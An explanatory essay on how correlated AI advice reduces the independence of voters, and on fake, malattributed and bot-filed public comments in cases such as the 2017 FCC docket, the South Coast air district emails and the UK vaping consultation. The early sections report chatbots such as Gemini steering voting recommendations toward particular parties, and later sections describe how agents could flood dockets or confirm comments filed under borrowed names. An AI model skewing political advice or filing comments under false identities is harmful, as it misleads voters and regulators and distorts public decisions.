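Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a separate collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they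 came from different companies. The paper also cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. If the million voters used five different assistants, they would probably still be less independent than if the assistants' errors were unrelated.

People who use the same model can get different advice. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) told Google's Gemini 3 Flash how 6,022 voters in Germany's 2025 election viewed taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. They compared Gemini's recommendations with those of a formula that uses experts' ratings of the parties to pick the one closest to each voter's views. The two agreed for just under 70 percent of voters.

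The disagreements tended to favor the far-right AfD, however. Gemini recommended it to 29 percent of the sample, compared with 19 or 20 percent for the formula and the 15 percent who had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula. If a million voters with the same mix of views had followed Gemini, the AfD would have received about 90,000 to 100,000 more votes than under the formula, mostly from people the formula matched with other parties on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest possible causes, such as how often each party appears in the training data, but could not establish one.

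Yet advice that tilts the overall vote can still improve most individual choices. For just over half of the voters, the same advice named a party closer to their views on the three issues than the one they had chosen, and for about 12 percent it named a more distant one. The gains were largest among people with little education or little interest in politics.

The Dutch data protection authority found a stronger tendency for chatbots to favor the same parties before the October 2025 election. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) compared four chatbots with two established voting aids. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80 percent. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), right-leaning preferences tended to lead to the far-right PVV (30 percent) and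 left-leaning ones to the GroenLinks-PvdA alliance (25 percent). Voters who followed this advice would form two opposed blocs of nearly equal size, at the expense of the other parties.

It is less clear how many people take such advice. In a Dutch survey of 1,220 people by de León, Votta and colleagues (2025), one in ten said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates, parties or election issues. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who asked AI whom to choose. Also before the elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. This evidence doesn't show how many people followed the advice or changed their votes because of it.

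### The effective number of independent voters

Statisticians have a formula for how much information correlated votes carry. If n voters have an average correlation of r between their votes, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. An r of 0 means that one agent's vote reveals nothing about another's, and an r of 1 means that they always vote the same way. On a question where yes and no are equally likely, an r of 0.5 means that two agents agree 75 percent of the time instead of 50.

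*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula by comparing variances. If each voter says yes with probability p, the share of yes votes among n independent voters has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between voters multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, because the voters' deviations cancel out less. The effective number of voters is the number of independent voters whose share of yes votes would have the same variance.

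For 1,000 agents at r = 0.5, the effective number is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. Adding agents barely raises this number, which can never exceed 1/r, so even a million agents at r = 0.5 count as about 2.

Much smaller correlations also matter in a large group. Suppose an assistant's chance π of advising "yes" is drawn at random once and then applies to every user. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which r equals the variance of π divided by p(1 − p). If p is one half and π typically differs from it by five percentage points, r is 0.0025/0.25 = 0.01. A million people who follow the assistant are then equivalent to about 100 independent voters.

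This undermines a classic argument for trusting majorities. The Condorcet jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, then a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these conditions. With correlated voters, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates the chance that the majority is right as

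Φ((p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/N)),

where p is now each voter's chance of being right, N is the effective number and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each of 1,000 independent agents is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is almost certain to be right. At r = 0.5, N is 2 and the majority is right about 61 percent of the time, so the other 999 agents add roughly one percentage point to what a single agent could do.

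Actual models come close to this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example on whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72 percent of the time, about as often as the best single model, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

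The jury theorem doesn't apply to pure matters of preference, where no answer is correct. The effective number is still relevant there, because it shows how little a large total may reveal about separate opinions. A tally counts every agent in full, so a thousand agents at r = 0.5 add a thousand entries towards the reversal threshold even though they provide only as much information as two independent voters.

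Estimating the correlation r requires many votes on different questions. A single lopsided result isn't enough, because if 95 percent of people dislike a proposal, even independent voters will agree nearly all the time. Researchers who study DAOs have a related measure, voting-bloc entropy, of how concentrated voting power is in groups with aligned interests.

### Human voters are correlated too

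Disqualifying votes because they are correlated would also disqualify many human votes. People follow parties, unions, churches and newspapers, and no real electorate meets Condorcet's condition that votes be independent. Official voting aids also give many people advice from a single formula.

Kohli's data partly support this objection. Ten people judging the same kinds of material were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent voters, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. Solving the formula for correlation gives roughly 0.08 to 0.17 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models. At those correlations, even an unlimited number of people would be equivalent to only 6 to 12 independent voters, compared with about 3 for models. The difference is therefore one of degree, and the comparison favours people because their own majority defined the correct answer. Kohli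 also estimated the human figures by sampling from pooled answers, without following individuals across questions.

A shared assistant's lean is hard to see from one conversation, and its developer can change it for all users at once. By contrast, voters can usually tell which way a newspaper leans, and rival papers pull their readers in different directions. Voting aids generally publish their method, which Atkinson and Saproza consider their main advantage over chatbots. In 2024, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked. Such an instruction could keep the million voters from becoming a bloc, but it also shows how much influence one company has over them.

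None of this is a reason to discount ballots in an election, since someone who follows a chatbot is as entitled to a vote as a union member who follows the union. The 300 agents that a firm invented are not entitled to vote, however varied the opinions they express. A poll, however, uses respondents as evidence about other people. If 300 of 1,600 respondents let the same assistant answer for them, and its lean gives their answers a correlation of 0.01, those 300 answers provide only about as much information as 75 independent ones.

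## Fake and borrowed names in public comment campaigns

Astroturfing means presenting a paid or organised campaign as spontaneous support from independent members of the public. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because such a campaign imitates a grassroots movement. The term describes a whole campaign, and any particular comment in it may or may not be false. Judging a comment requires knowing whether the person named on it exists and agreed to it, and who wrote the text.

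Whether a comment's wording is original doesn't determine whether the person named on it agreed to it. If a café owner willingly signs a trade association's letter against a tax rule, the comment is genuine even if a thousand other people sign the same words. If a lobbyist writes an original, well-argued letter and puts the café owner's name on it without asking, the comment is false.

| | The named person wrote the text | A campaign wrote it | A language model wrote it |
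|---|---|---|---|
| The person exists and agreed | Ordinary comment | Form letter in a mass comment campaign | AI-assisted comment |
| The person exists but did not agree | Someone else refiled an old comment | Malattributed comment | Malattributed comment |
| The person does not exist | – | Invented commenter | Invented commenter |

A mass comment campaign is an organised drive in which many real people send the same or similar comments. It is lawful, and its organisers are usually open about running it. A malattributed comment is one filed under the name of a person who did not write or approve it.

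A campaign can be astroturfing even if everyone named in it agreed to take part. The anti-smoking group Génération Sans Tabac reports in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* that almost all the AI-generated replies to a European Union consultation on tobacco came from one tool built by Philip Morris International. The company promoted the tool in tobacconists' shops, in emails to customers and on its website, with its own name in small print. Customers who used the tool agreed to comment, but readers of the replies could not easily tell who had organised them. An opinion piece in The Critic objects that 18,480 replies are not many for taxes that affect tens of millions of people, and that an EU consultation on daylight saving drew 4.6 million. The low number is a good reason to think many of the people were real and meant what they sent, but it doesn't justify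 putting the company's name in small print.

### The net neutrality docket of 2017

The largest documented case of false names predates chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that 18 million of them were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

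About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported the repeal and came from a campaign funded by the largest broadband companies. Their group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment, on outside firms to run it, according to NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021). The firms were lead generators, which normally collect the contact details of possible customers for advertisers. They were supposed to find people willing to put their names to a comment, but instead they copied names they already had, and one set came from a data breach, according to the Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). These were mostly malattributed comments, in which real people appeared to endorse a campaign's text. The same scheme produced 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress, according to *New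 York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021), a statement from Free Press, which campaigned for the rules.

Another 9.3 million fake comments took the opposite side, in favor of keeping the FCC's rules. A single college student in California apparently sent about 7.7 million of these. The student used software and invented names rather than stolen identities, and had no industry funding. This was a Sybil attack in its simplest form, and it produced nearly as many comments as the broadband campaign bought.

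The two sets of fakes largely cancelled out, leaving supporters of net neutrality with a net gain of about 0.8 million comments. About 4 million comments were genuine, so a gain of that size could have reversed a genuine majority for repeal only if that majority was under 60 percent. The effect on percentages was much larger, because fakes on both sides make a public that largely agrees look divided. If all 4 million genuine comments had opposed the repeal, counting every comment would have shown only about 61 percent opposed.

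James also took action against the companies that supplied the names. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. In 2023 her office announced settlements worth another $615,000 with three more lead generators. The office had found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and the penalties fell on their contractors.

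This limits how much such penalties deter. In the cost condition for a Sybil attack, a fine makes an identity more expensive only for someone who expects to pay it. Contractors now have a reason to charge more or keep better records. The client gains if the rule changes, but a client who leaves the names to a contractor and asks no questions may expect to pay nothing extra.

### The South Coast emails of 2025

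The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, and heat pumps were to make up 30 percent of sales by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

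Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. Its agenda items usually attract fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

The Los Angeles Times found from public records that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

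CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each of the 20,000 messages came from a different person, about 4 percent of those approached responded. By his account, this was a mass comment campaign that was unusually large for the district, but the people in it had agreed to take part.

The district's staff had reasons to doubt this. One email thanked their executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his agency had drafted. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address. The shared address is weak evidence, since a platform might send all its users' letters from one account. The mistaken thanks suggest that nobody read that email carefully, but the same is true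 of many form letters that people sign willingly.

#### What five replies can show

The staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

If the three remembered correctly, at least three emails were misattributed. Five replies are too few to show that 60 percent of the 20,000 were. If the five were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all the named people who would deny having written runs from about 15 percent to about 95 percent. This is the range of shares that the usual statistical standard does not rule out. If the share were 15 percent, three or more denials among five replies would occur about 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 95 percent, three or fewer would occur about 2.5 percent of the time. In a batch of 20,000 emails, the range is from about 3,000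 false ones to about 19,000.

The five were not a random sample, either. Someone who finds their name on a letter they never wrote may be more likely to reply than someone who sent it and forgot about it, but an invented person never replies. The false share of the 172 emails could be anywhere from 2 percent, if all 167 people who didn't reply had sent theirs, to 99 percent, if none had. If everyone had replied and 60 percent had denied writing, the interval would have been about 53 to 67 percent, which would have been strong evidence of a largely false campaign. The district correctly said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

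#### Whether AI wrote the emails

There is even less evidence about who wrote the text. The Los Angeles Times could not establish how the campaign had used AI, and CiviClick did not answer its questions at first. Clevinger later denied that the company had used AI for this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. Neither man is neutral, and nobody has published platform records that would show whether the campaign used AI.

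#### Whether the emails changed the vote

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have a commercial reason to say so. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a modest influence could have mattered.

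The board was also under other pressure, so this record doesn't show how it would have voted without the emails. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. The federal prosecutor for the area had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and in 2023 an appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against the rules, and many opponents worried about the cost.

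#### The calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health groups asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate (Sierra Club, *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate*, 2026). The next month, 22 state and local elected officials made a similar request in a letter that also covered emails in the San Francisco Bay Area (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). When Takemura wrote in mid-March, no formal investigation had begun. The district was considering checking the emails more aggressively and setting up a secure site for future comments.

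A California law in force since 2019 requires automated online accounts to disclose that they are bots when they try to influence people on political or commercial matters. It doesn't mention AI, and it is unclear whether it covers a company that sends letters under individuals' names. The advocates mainly want to know whether someone committed fraud or identity theft, which doesn't depend on whether a model wrote the letters.

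### The Bay Area, North Carolina and Ohio

The Bay Area campaign was much smaller. The region's air district was deciding when homeowners would have to replace old gas water heaters with electric ones. According to a Sierra Club statement (2026), an industry association called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to send emails against the district's rules. The Bay Area Council, a business group, backed the coalition.

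The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the emails that carried their names. This is stronger evidence of false attribution than the South Coast replies, because forgetfulness is less likely to explain ten denials in a small campaign. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the software company sent at least 85 emails. If the ten were among 85, they made up about 12 percent, and the names of people the reporters didn't reach may have been misused too. But the use of a platform to send the emails doesn't show that all 85 were forged.

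Green also found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council was campaigning against the rules at the time and did not say what the money was for. Takemura dates the disputed emails to 2025, so the disclosures don't show that Chevron paid for them. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. As in Los Angeles, it is hard to tell how much the emails influenced that recommendation.

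In North Carolina, CiviClick's platform carried emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to people they took to be their constituents, and learned that those people had not sent anything and did not know what the commissioners were talking about. E&E News reported this in 2025, according to Takemura. Two cases are not enough to estimate how many of the emails were false, but they show that officials can discover a false name by replying to a message.

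Officials in Ohio have received similar comments against renewable energy, some in the names of people who had not authorised them and some in the names of people who apparently don't exist. State regulators have done little about it, according to *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a digest by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

### The British vaping consultation of 2023

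In October 2023 the British government opened an eight-week consultation on its plans to phase out smoking and discourage young people from vaping, including a proposal to restrict the sale of disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses. Officials identified 90,835 of them, or 76 percent, as the work of automated programs and analysed only the remaining 27,921.

In the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the data in the rejected responses did not fit the order in which a person would fill in the form by hand. Many of these responses were also duplicates that arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses.

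Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore investigated the episode in a paper published in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They obtained a summary and a data file from the health department through a freedom of information request. *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a detailed account of the paper by the news site Bot Mutiny, gives their main findings. All but two of the 90,835 responses answered just three questions. More than 99.9 percent opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and nearly all listed social media as where the respondent had heard of the consultation.

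Counting every response would have reversed the result, showing 81.3 percent against the restrictions, whereas 79.6 percent of the valid respondents supported them. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question and everyone who did not support the restrictions opposed them, supporters led by about 16,500, and the sender submitted more than five times the number of entries needed to overcome that lead. The added entries did not affect the outcome because officials removed them, and the government went ahead with the ban.

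Newspapers and websites described the senders as AI, but the data give no reason to assume this. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, wrote that "artificial intelligence bots" had created the responses, and The Guardian suggested that this was the first coordinated attempt to use AI to derail health policy. Maani and Gilmore don't say what technology the sender used. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice selections and no written answers. A language model is useful for writing varied text or navigating an unfamiliar website, but a short conventional script can select the same three answers 90,000 times. The duplicates and high speed fit a script at least as well as an agent.

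This is therefore a well-documented Sybil attack, but not a documented AI agent bloc. There was no text, so the question of whether a model or a campaign wrote it doesn't arise. The entries did not each come from a separate respondent, so it makes little difference whether any of them used a real person's details.

Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's classification. The department first refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, then withheld the technical and demographic data under national security and law enforcement exemptions. The repetition and the three-question pattern still make a large error unlikely, since nearly 91,000 people would hardly skip the same questions and agree so completely by chance.

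The sender remains unknown. Maani and Gilmore consider a coordinated campaign likely, but say the evidence does not establish its source, intent or commercial sponsorship. They point to earlier efforts by the tobacco industry, including the consultation on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came through campaigns. This comparison shows that the industry had a reason to organise responses and had done so before, but not that it had used false respondents, because campaign responses can come from real people who agreed to send them.

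The University of Bath's press release on the study, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), calls the attempt the first documented case of its kind in public health. Automated filing had already occurred on a far larger scale in the net neutrality docket.

### Evidence that an AI agent sent the comments

In an article on the South Coast emails, Planning Magazine wrote that "AI agents" were diluting communities' voices in Los Angeles and elsewhere. Nobody has shown that an agent filed the Los Angeles emails, and even the use of AI to write them is in dispute. CiviClick and Speak4 advertise AI features, but a platform can send letters with ordinary software, whether or not a model drafted them.

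The evidence for false names is much better than the evidence for what wrote the comments, because investigators can ask the people whose names appear. Ten Bay Area residents could say that they had not written a letter, but they had no way of knowing what had written it. An agency sees only the text, the time of arrival and perhaps an internet address. These can reveal automation, as they did in Britain, but an agent and a script may leave the same traces. Fluent prose may suggest a language model, but a person could have pasted it into the form, as in almost all the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected.

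To prove that an agent filed a comment, an investigator would usually need evidence from the sender, such as the platform's logs, its bills from a model provider or testimony from its staff. The net neutrality case is well documented because James's office had the legal power to demand companies' records, while the air district could only write to 172 people and wait for replies.

An agent that files varied letters one at a time would be much harder to notice than 90,835 near-identical questionnaires, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common agents are. Maani told The Guardian that the threat is future campaigns that become harder to catch.

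Agencies can deal with borrowed names without identifying the software by asking each named person to confirm a comment before it enters the docket. This would have stopped the Bay Area and North Carolina letters if the requests had reached the real people. But the sender usually supplies the contact details, so a campaign can give a real person's name with an email address it controls and confirm the comment itself. An agent can do this as easily as it can fill in the form.

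## What the number of comments can tell an agency

Fake comments would matter much less if nobody gave weight to the number of comments, and in US law a comment is not a vote. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires an agency to give "interested persons" a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments". A court can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored a significant point. If 300 of a firm's agents object that the tax rule would double the paperwork for small shops, the agency has one objection to answer. It must also answer a single accountant who notices that the rule contradicts the tax code, and that objection is a greater threat to the rule.

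Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, gives two more reasons to ignore comment totals. The laws that authorize most rules do not require agencies to follow public opinion, and generally do not allow it. Commenters also select themselves, so even a docket with no fake comments is a poor guide to public opinion.

On this view, floods are a nuisance rather than a threat. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), by the researchers whose report informed ACUS's recommendation, concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulation. The researchers knew of no evidence that fakes had done widespread harm to the content of rules. But they relied partly on interviews in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, with officials who could describe only the fakes they had noticed.

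The argument also applies only to fake comments that add to a total. An agency may lawfully change a rule in response to facts, so a single comment from an invented café owner about invented costs could do harm. Brookings, one of whose authors worked on the earlier research, expects language models to make such comments more persuasive. Its main reassurance is that agency staff usually check factual claims before relying on them.

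### Guidance from ACUS and the White House

ACUS adopted its recommendation on June 17, 2021 (Free State Foundation, 2021). The recommendation advises agencies to use CAPTCHAs and software that groups duplicate comments, and to tell the public what kinds of comment would help. It also suggests that agencies welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of thousands of identical ones, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*.

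The people who worked on the recommendation disagreed about whether the number of comments matters. Some wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns because rulemaking is not a vote. Others thought that campaigns could show what the public values, or how many people would comply with a rule. The number who would comply matters even to an official with no interest in public opinion. If 5,000 landlords write that they will not register their properties, the agency learns something about whether its rule will work, provided that the comments come from 5,000 different, real landlords.

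The White House treated floods of comments mainly as a workload problem. In a 2024 statement, Revesz, then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, described a tool that had reduced 300,000 comments on one proposed rule to 30,000 distinct ones. His office was working on further checks against abuse of regulations.gov and had set up a group for agencies to share advice about false names.

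In April 2026, ACUS advertised for consultants to study how agencies process comments, including their use of contractors and AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). In October it asked the public for views. Its members are due to consider the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, so until then its main advice on mass comments will predate ChatGPT.

### Whether numbers change rules

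Officials could still respond to the number of comments even if the law gives it no weight. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns on rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed between 2012 and 2016. The agency gave the campaigns some procedural attention, but they had little apparent effect on the substance of its rules. Prasad, in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, described the effect on final rules as possibly negligible.

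Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, a much larger study, points the other way. It analysed 42 million comments and 25,000 draft and final documents from 40 federal agencies. Agencies were more likely to address environmental justice (how fairly environmental harms fall on different communities) in the final document when comments raised it. They were also more likely to change the text when more groups and individuals raised the issue, even after the study accounted for the overall level of attention.

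The two findings are compatible if agencies add a discussion of what people complained about without changing the requirements. Judge-Lord's *Conclusion* partly supports this reading. Large numbers of comments made agencies more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice, but where the draft already had one, rules with more comments were less likely to change. Judge-Lord suggests that agencies had expected scrutiny of these rules and settled their position beforehand.

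Neither study can isolate the effect of the count. An issue that moves 50,000 people to write probably also attracts lawyers, reporters and members of Congress, any of whom might have caused a rule to change. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* examines whether campaigns influence agencies directly or through the elected officials who oversee them. If a senator calls the agency after seeing a large total, the number has had an effect even if the staff who read the comments ignored it.

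The content of comments does seem to matter. *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while substantive comments succeeded significantly less often.

Most of this research is about federal agencies, where career staff usually draft the replies and a court may later read them. A local or regional board is more exposed to pressure from the number of comments. Its members may be elected officials, or appointees who answer to them, and they vote in public on matters their constituents have just written to them about. An elected member can reasonably care how many constituents object, so false names in the South Coast emails would be more serious than the same names in an EPA docket. But there is little evidence that the number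 of comments influences boards, and in the South Coast case that evidence is mainly opinion.

Some scholars want federal agencies to give more weight to the number of comments. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of public views and preferences. Agencies that did this would need to know much more than they do now about who sent the comments.

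### The count on regulations.gov

For several years of dockets, even the number of comments is uncertain, because a form field on regulations.gov let anyone raise the total. This probably explains why the site showed nearly 500,000 comments on the White House budget office's grants rule in July 2026, about three times the true number. The Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026) cited the volume as a sign of concern. McKenzie (2026), in *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response*, quoted an officer of the American Association for the Advancement of Science who did the same.

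Marcum and Haddad, in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), noticed that the total of 500,000 didn't fit the rate at which the office was receiving and posting comments. The office had posted about 50,000, and they judged the true number to be closer to that. Days earlier, their own analysis for Tech Policy Press had repeated the site's figure of over 200,000 comments awaiting publication. Since two specialists who had downloaded the whole docket took the site's number at face value, it is understandable that reporters did too.

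Marcum and Haddad later looked for other inflated totals in a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. Most totals were close to the number of comments posted. The largest exception was a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model, with 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online had 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that anyone had inflated these numbers, but knew of no other explanation. The site's managers did not correct the old totals when they removed the field, so the totals could mislead anyone who uses them to study public participation.

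The field did have a legitimate use. A reader who replied to the July article had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 with a claimed count of more than 99 comments, and found that the inflated counts never came from legitimate organisations, which have reputations to protect with the agencies they are trying to persuade. The reader suggested letting registered organisations upload their members' comments in bulk, because otherwise they will send each member to the site separately. This fits ACUS's advice to welcome one comment with many signatures. But the site now counts submissions, so a letter signed by 50,000 people adds one to the total.

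Even a correct total doesn't show how many people reached their view independently. In the Tech Policy Press analysis, form letters made up only about 16 percent of the comments on the grants rule. Nearly nine in ten of the comments in favour came from a single campaign, while most opponents used their own wording, so Marcum and Haddad concluded that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. That inference was reasonable when it took many writers to produce varied wording, but one actor can now have a model write 50,000 different letters. In this case, scientific societies had also given their members online tools to help them write. Varied wording is therefore no longer good evidence that opposition is genuine, although nothing suggests that this opposition was fake.

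### Telling fake comments from real ones

Readers could not reliably recognize machine-written comments even before ChatGPT. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had an early language model write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. He submitted them to the federal comment site, where they made up more than half of the comments received. When he asked people to sort the model's comments from the public's, they did no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his so it could disregard them.

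Software does better than people, though its error rates vary widely. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and withdrew it within months. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors of either kind. They tested the detectors on reviews, news articles, résumés and other common kinds of writing rather than docket comments, and AI models have changed since then.

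Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the comments it flags if fakes are rare. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments, and its detector catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of genuine comments. The result depends on how many fakes there are:

| | 10% of comments are fake | 1% of comments are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake comments flagged | 1,900 of 2,000 | 190 of 200 |
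| Genuine comments flagged | 360 of 18,000 | 396 of 19,800 |
| All flagged comments | 2,260 | 586 |
| Genuine share of flagged comments | 16% | 68% |

If the agency deleted every comment the detector flagged, it would discard comments from 360 real people in the first case and 396 in the second. In the second case, it would delete two genuine comments for every fake one.

These figures also depend on the assumption that every AI-written comment is fake. A detector evaluates only the text, so it would flag a sincere complaint that a café owner tidied up with a chatbot, and miss a letter that a lobbyist wrote by hand and signed with someone else's name. Suppose that a tenth of the 18,000 genuine commenters in the first case used a model to write their comments, and that the detector catches these as often as it catches fakes. It would then flag 2,034 genuine comments and 1,900 fakes. Brookings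 points out that it isn't clear what an agency could do with such a flag, since the APA requires only that the commenter be a person, even if a model drafted the text.

A detector is more useful for estimating how much of a docket a model wrote. If it catches a share d of AI-written comments and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, and it flags a share x of the whole docket, then the AI-written share is

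(x − f) / (d − f).

In the second case in the table, x is 586/20,000, or 2.93 percent, and the formula correctly gives 1 percent, even though most of the individual flags are wrong. But the estimate is accurate only if the error rates are. If the detector flags 3 percent of genuine comments and the agency believes it flags 2 percent, the agency will estimate about 2 percent, twice the true share.

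### The cost of reading a flood

Varied machine-written comments also undo much of the benefit of software that groups duplicates. A full-time employee who spent five minutes on each comment would need about 15 months to read the 30,000 distinct comments that Revesz described. If a model had reworded all 300,000 so that the software could not group any, the same employee would need more than twelve years. Brookings expected that advocates who want to delay a rule might find this appealing.

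The rule that only substance counts doesn't help here, because a model can produce substance as well as volume. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals' comments tended to contain little new information, while organised interests filed massive comments that seemed designed to fill the record for later lawsuits. Agents could make this tactic affordable to many more people. If a firm's 300 agents each raise a different plausible objection, the agency has 300 points to consider, and any significant one it overlooks could become an argument in court, even if the number of comments persuades no one.

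Limits on automated filing help keep a comment site from being overwhelmed, but they can still let one sender file a large number of comments. When Brookings described regulations.gov, organisations with permission to file comments automatically could send at most 500 an hour, or 12,000 a day. The site's managers can withdraw permission from a sender who abuses it, but they may not recognise a stream of varied, plausible comments as abuse.

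Brookings warns that public comment would become less useful to everyone if agencies discounted all comments because any of them might be fake. It also notes that the APA does not permit agencies to do this.

### AI tools that sort comments

Some agencies now use AI to help read comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. An agency that labels every comment as for or against can count them like votes, although the law doesn't require it to, and the count will include any fake comments in the docket.

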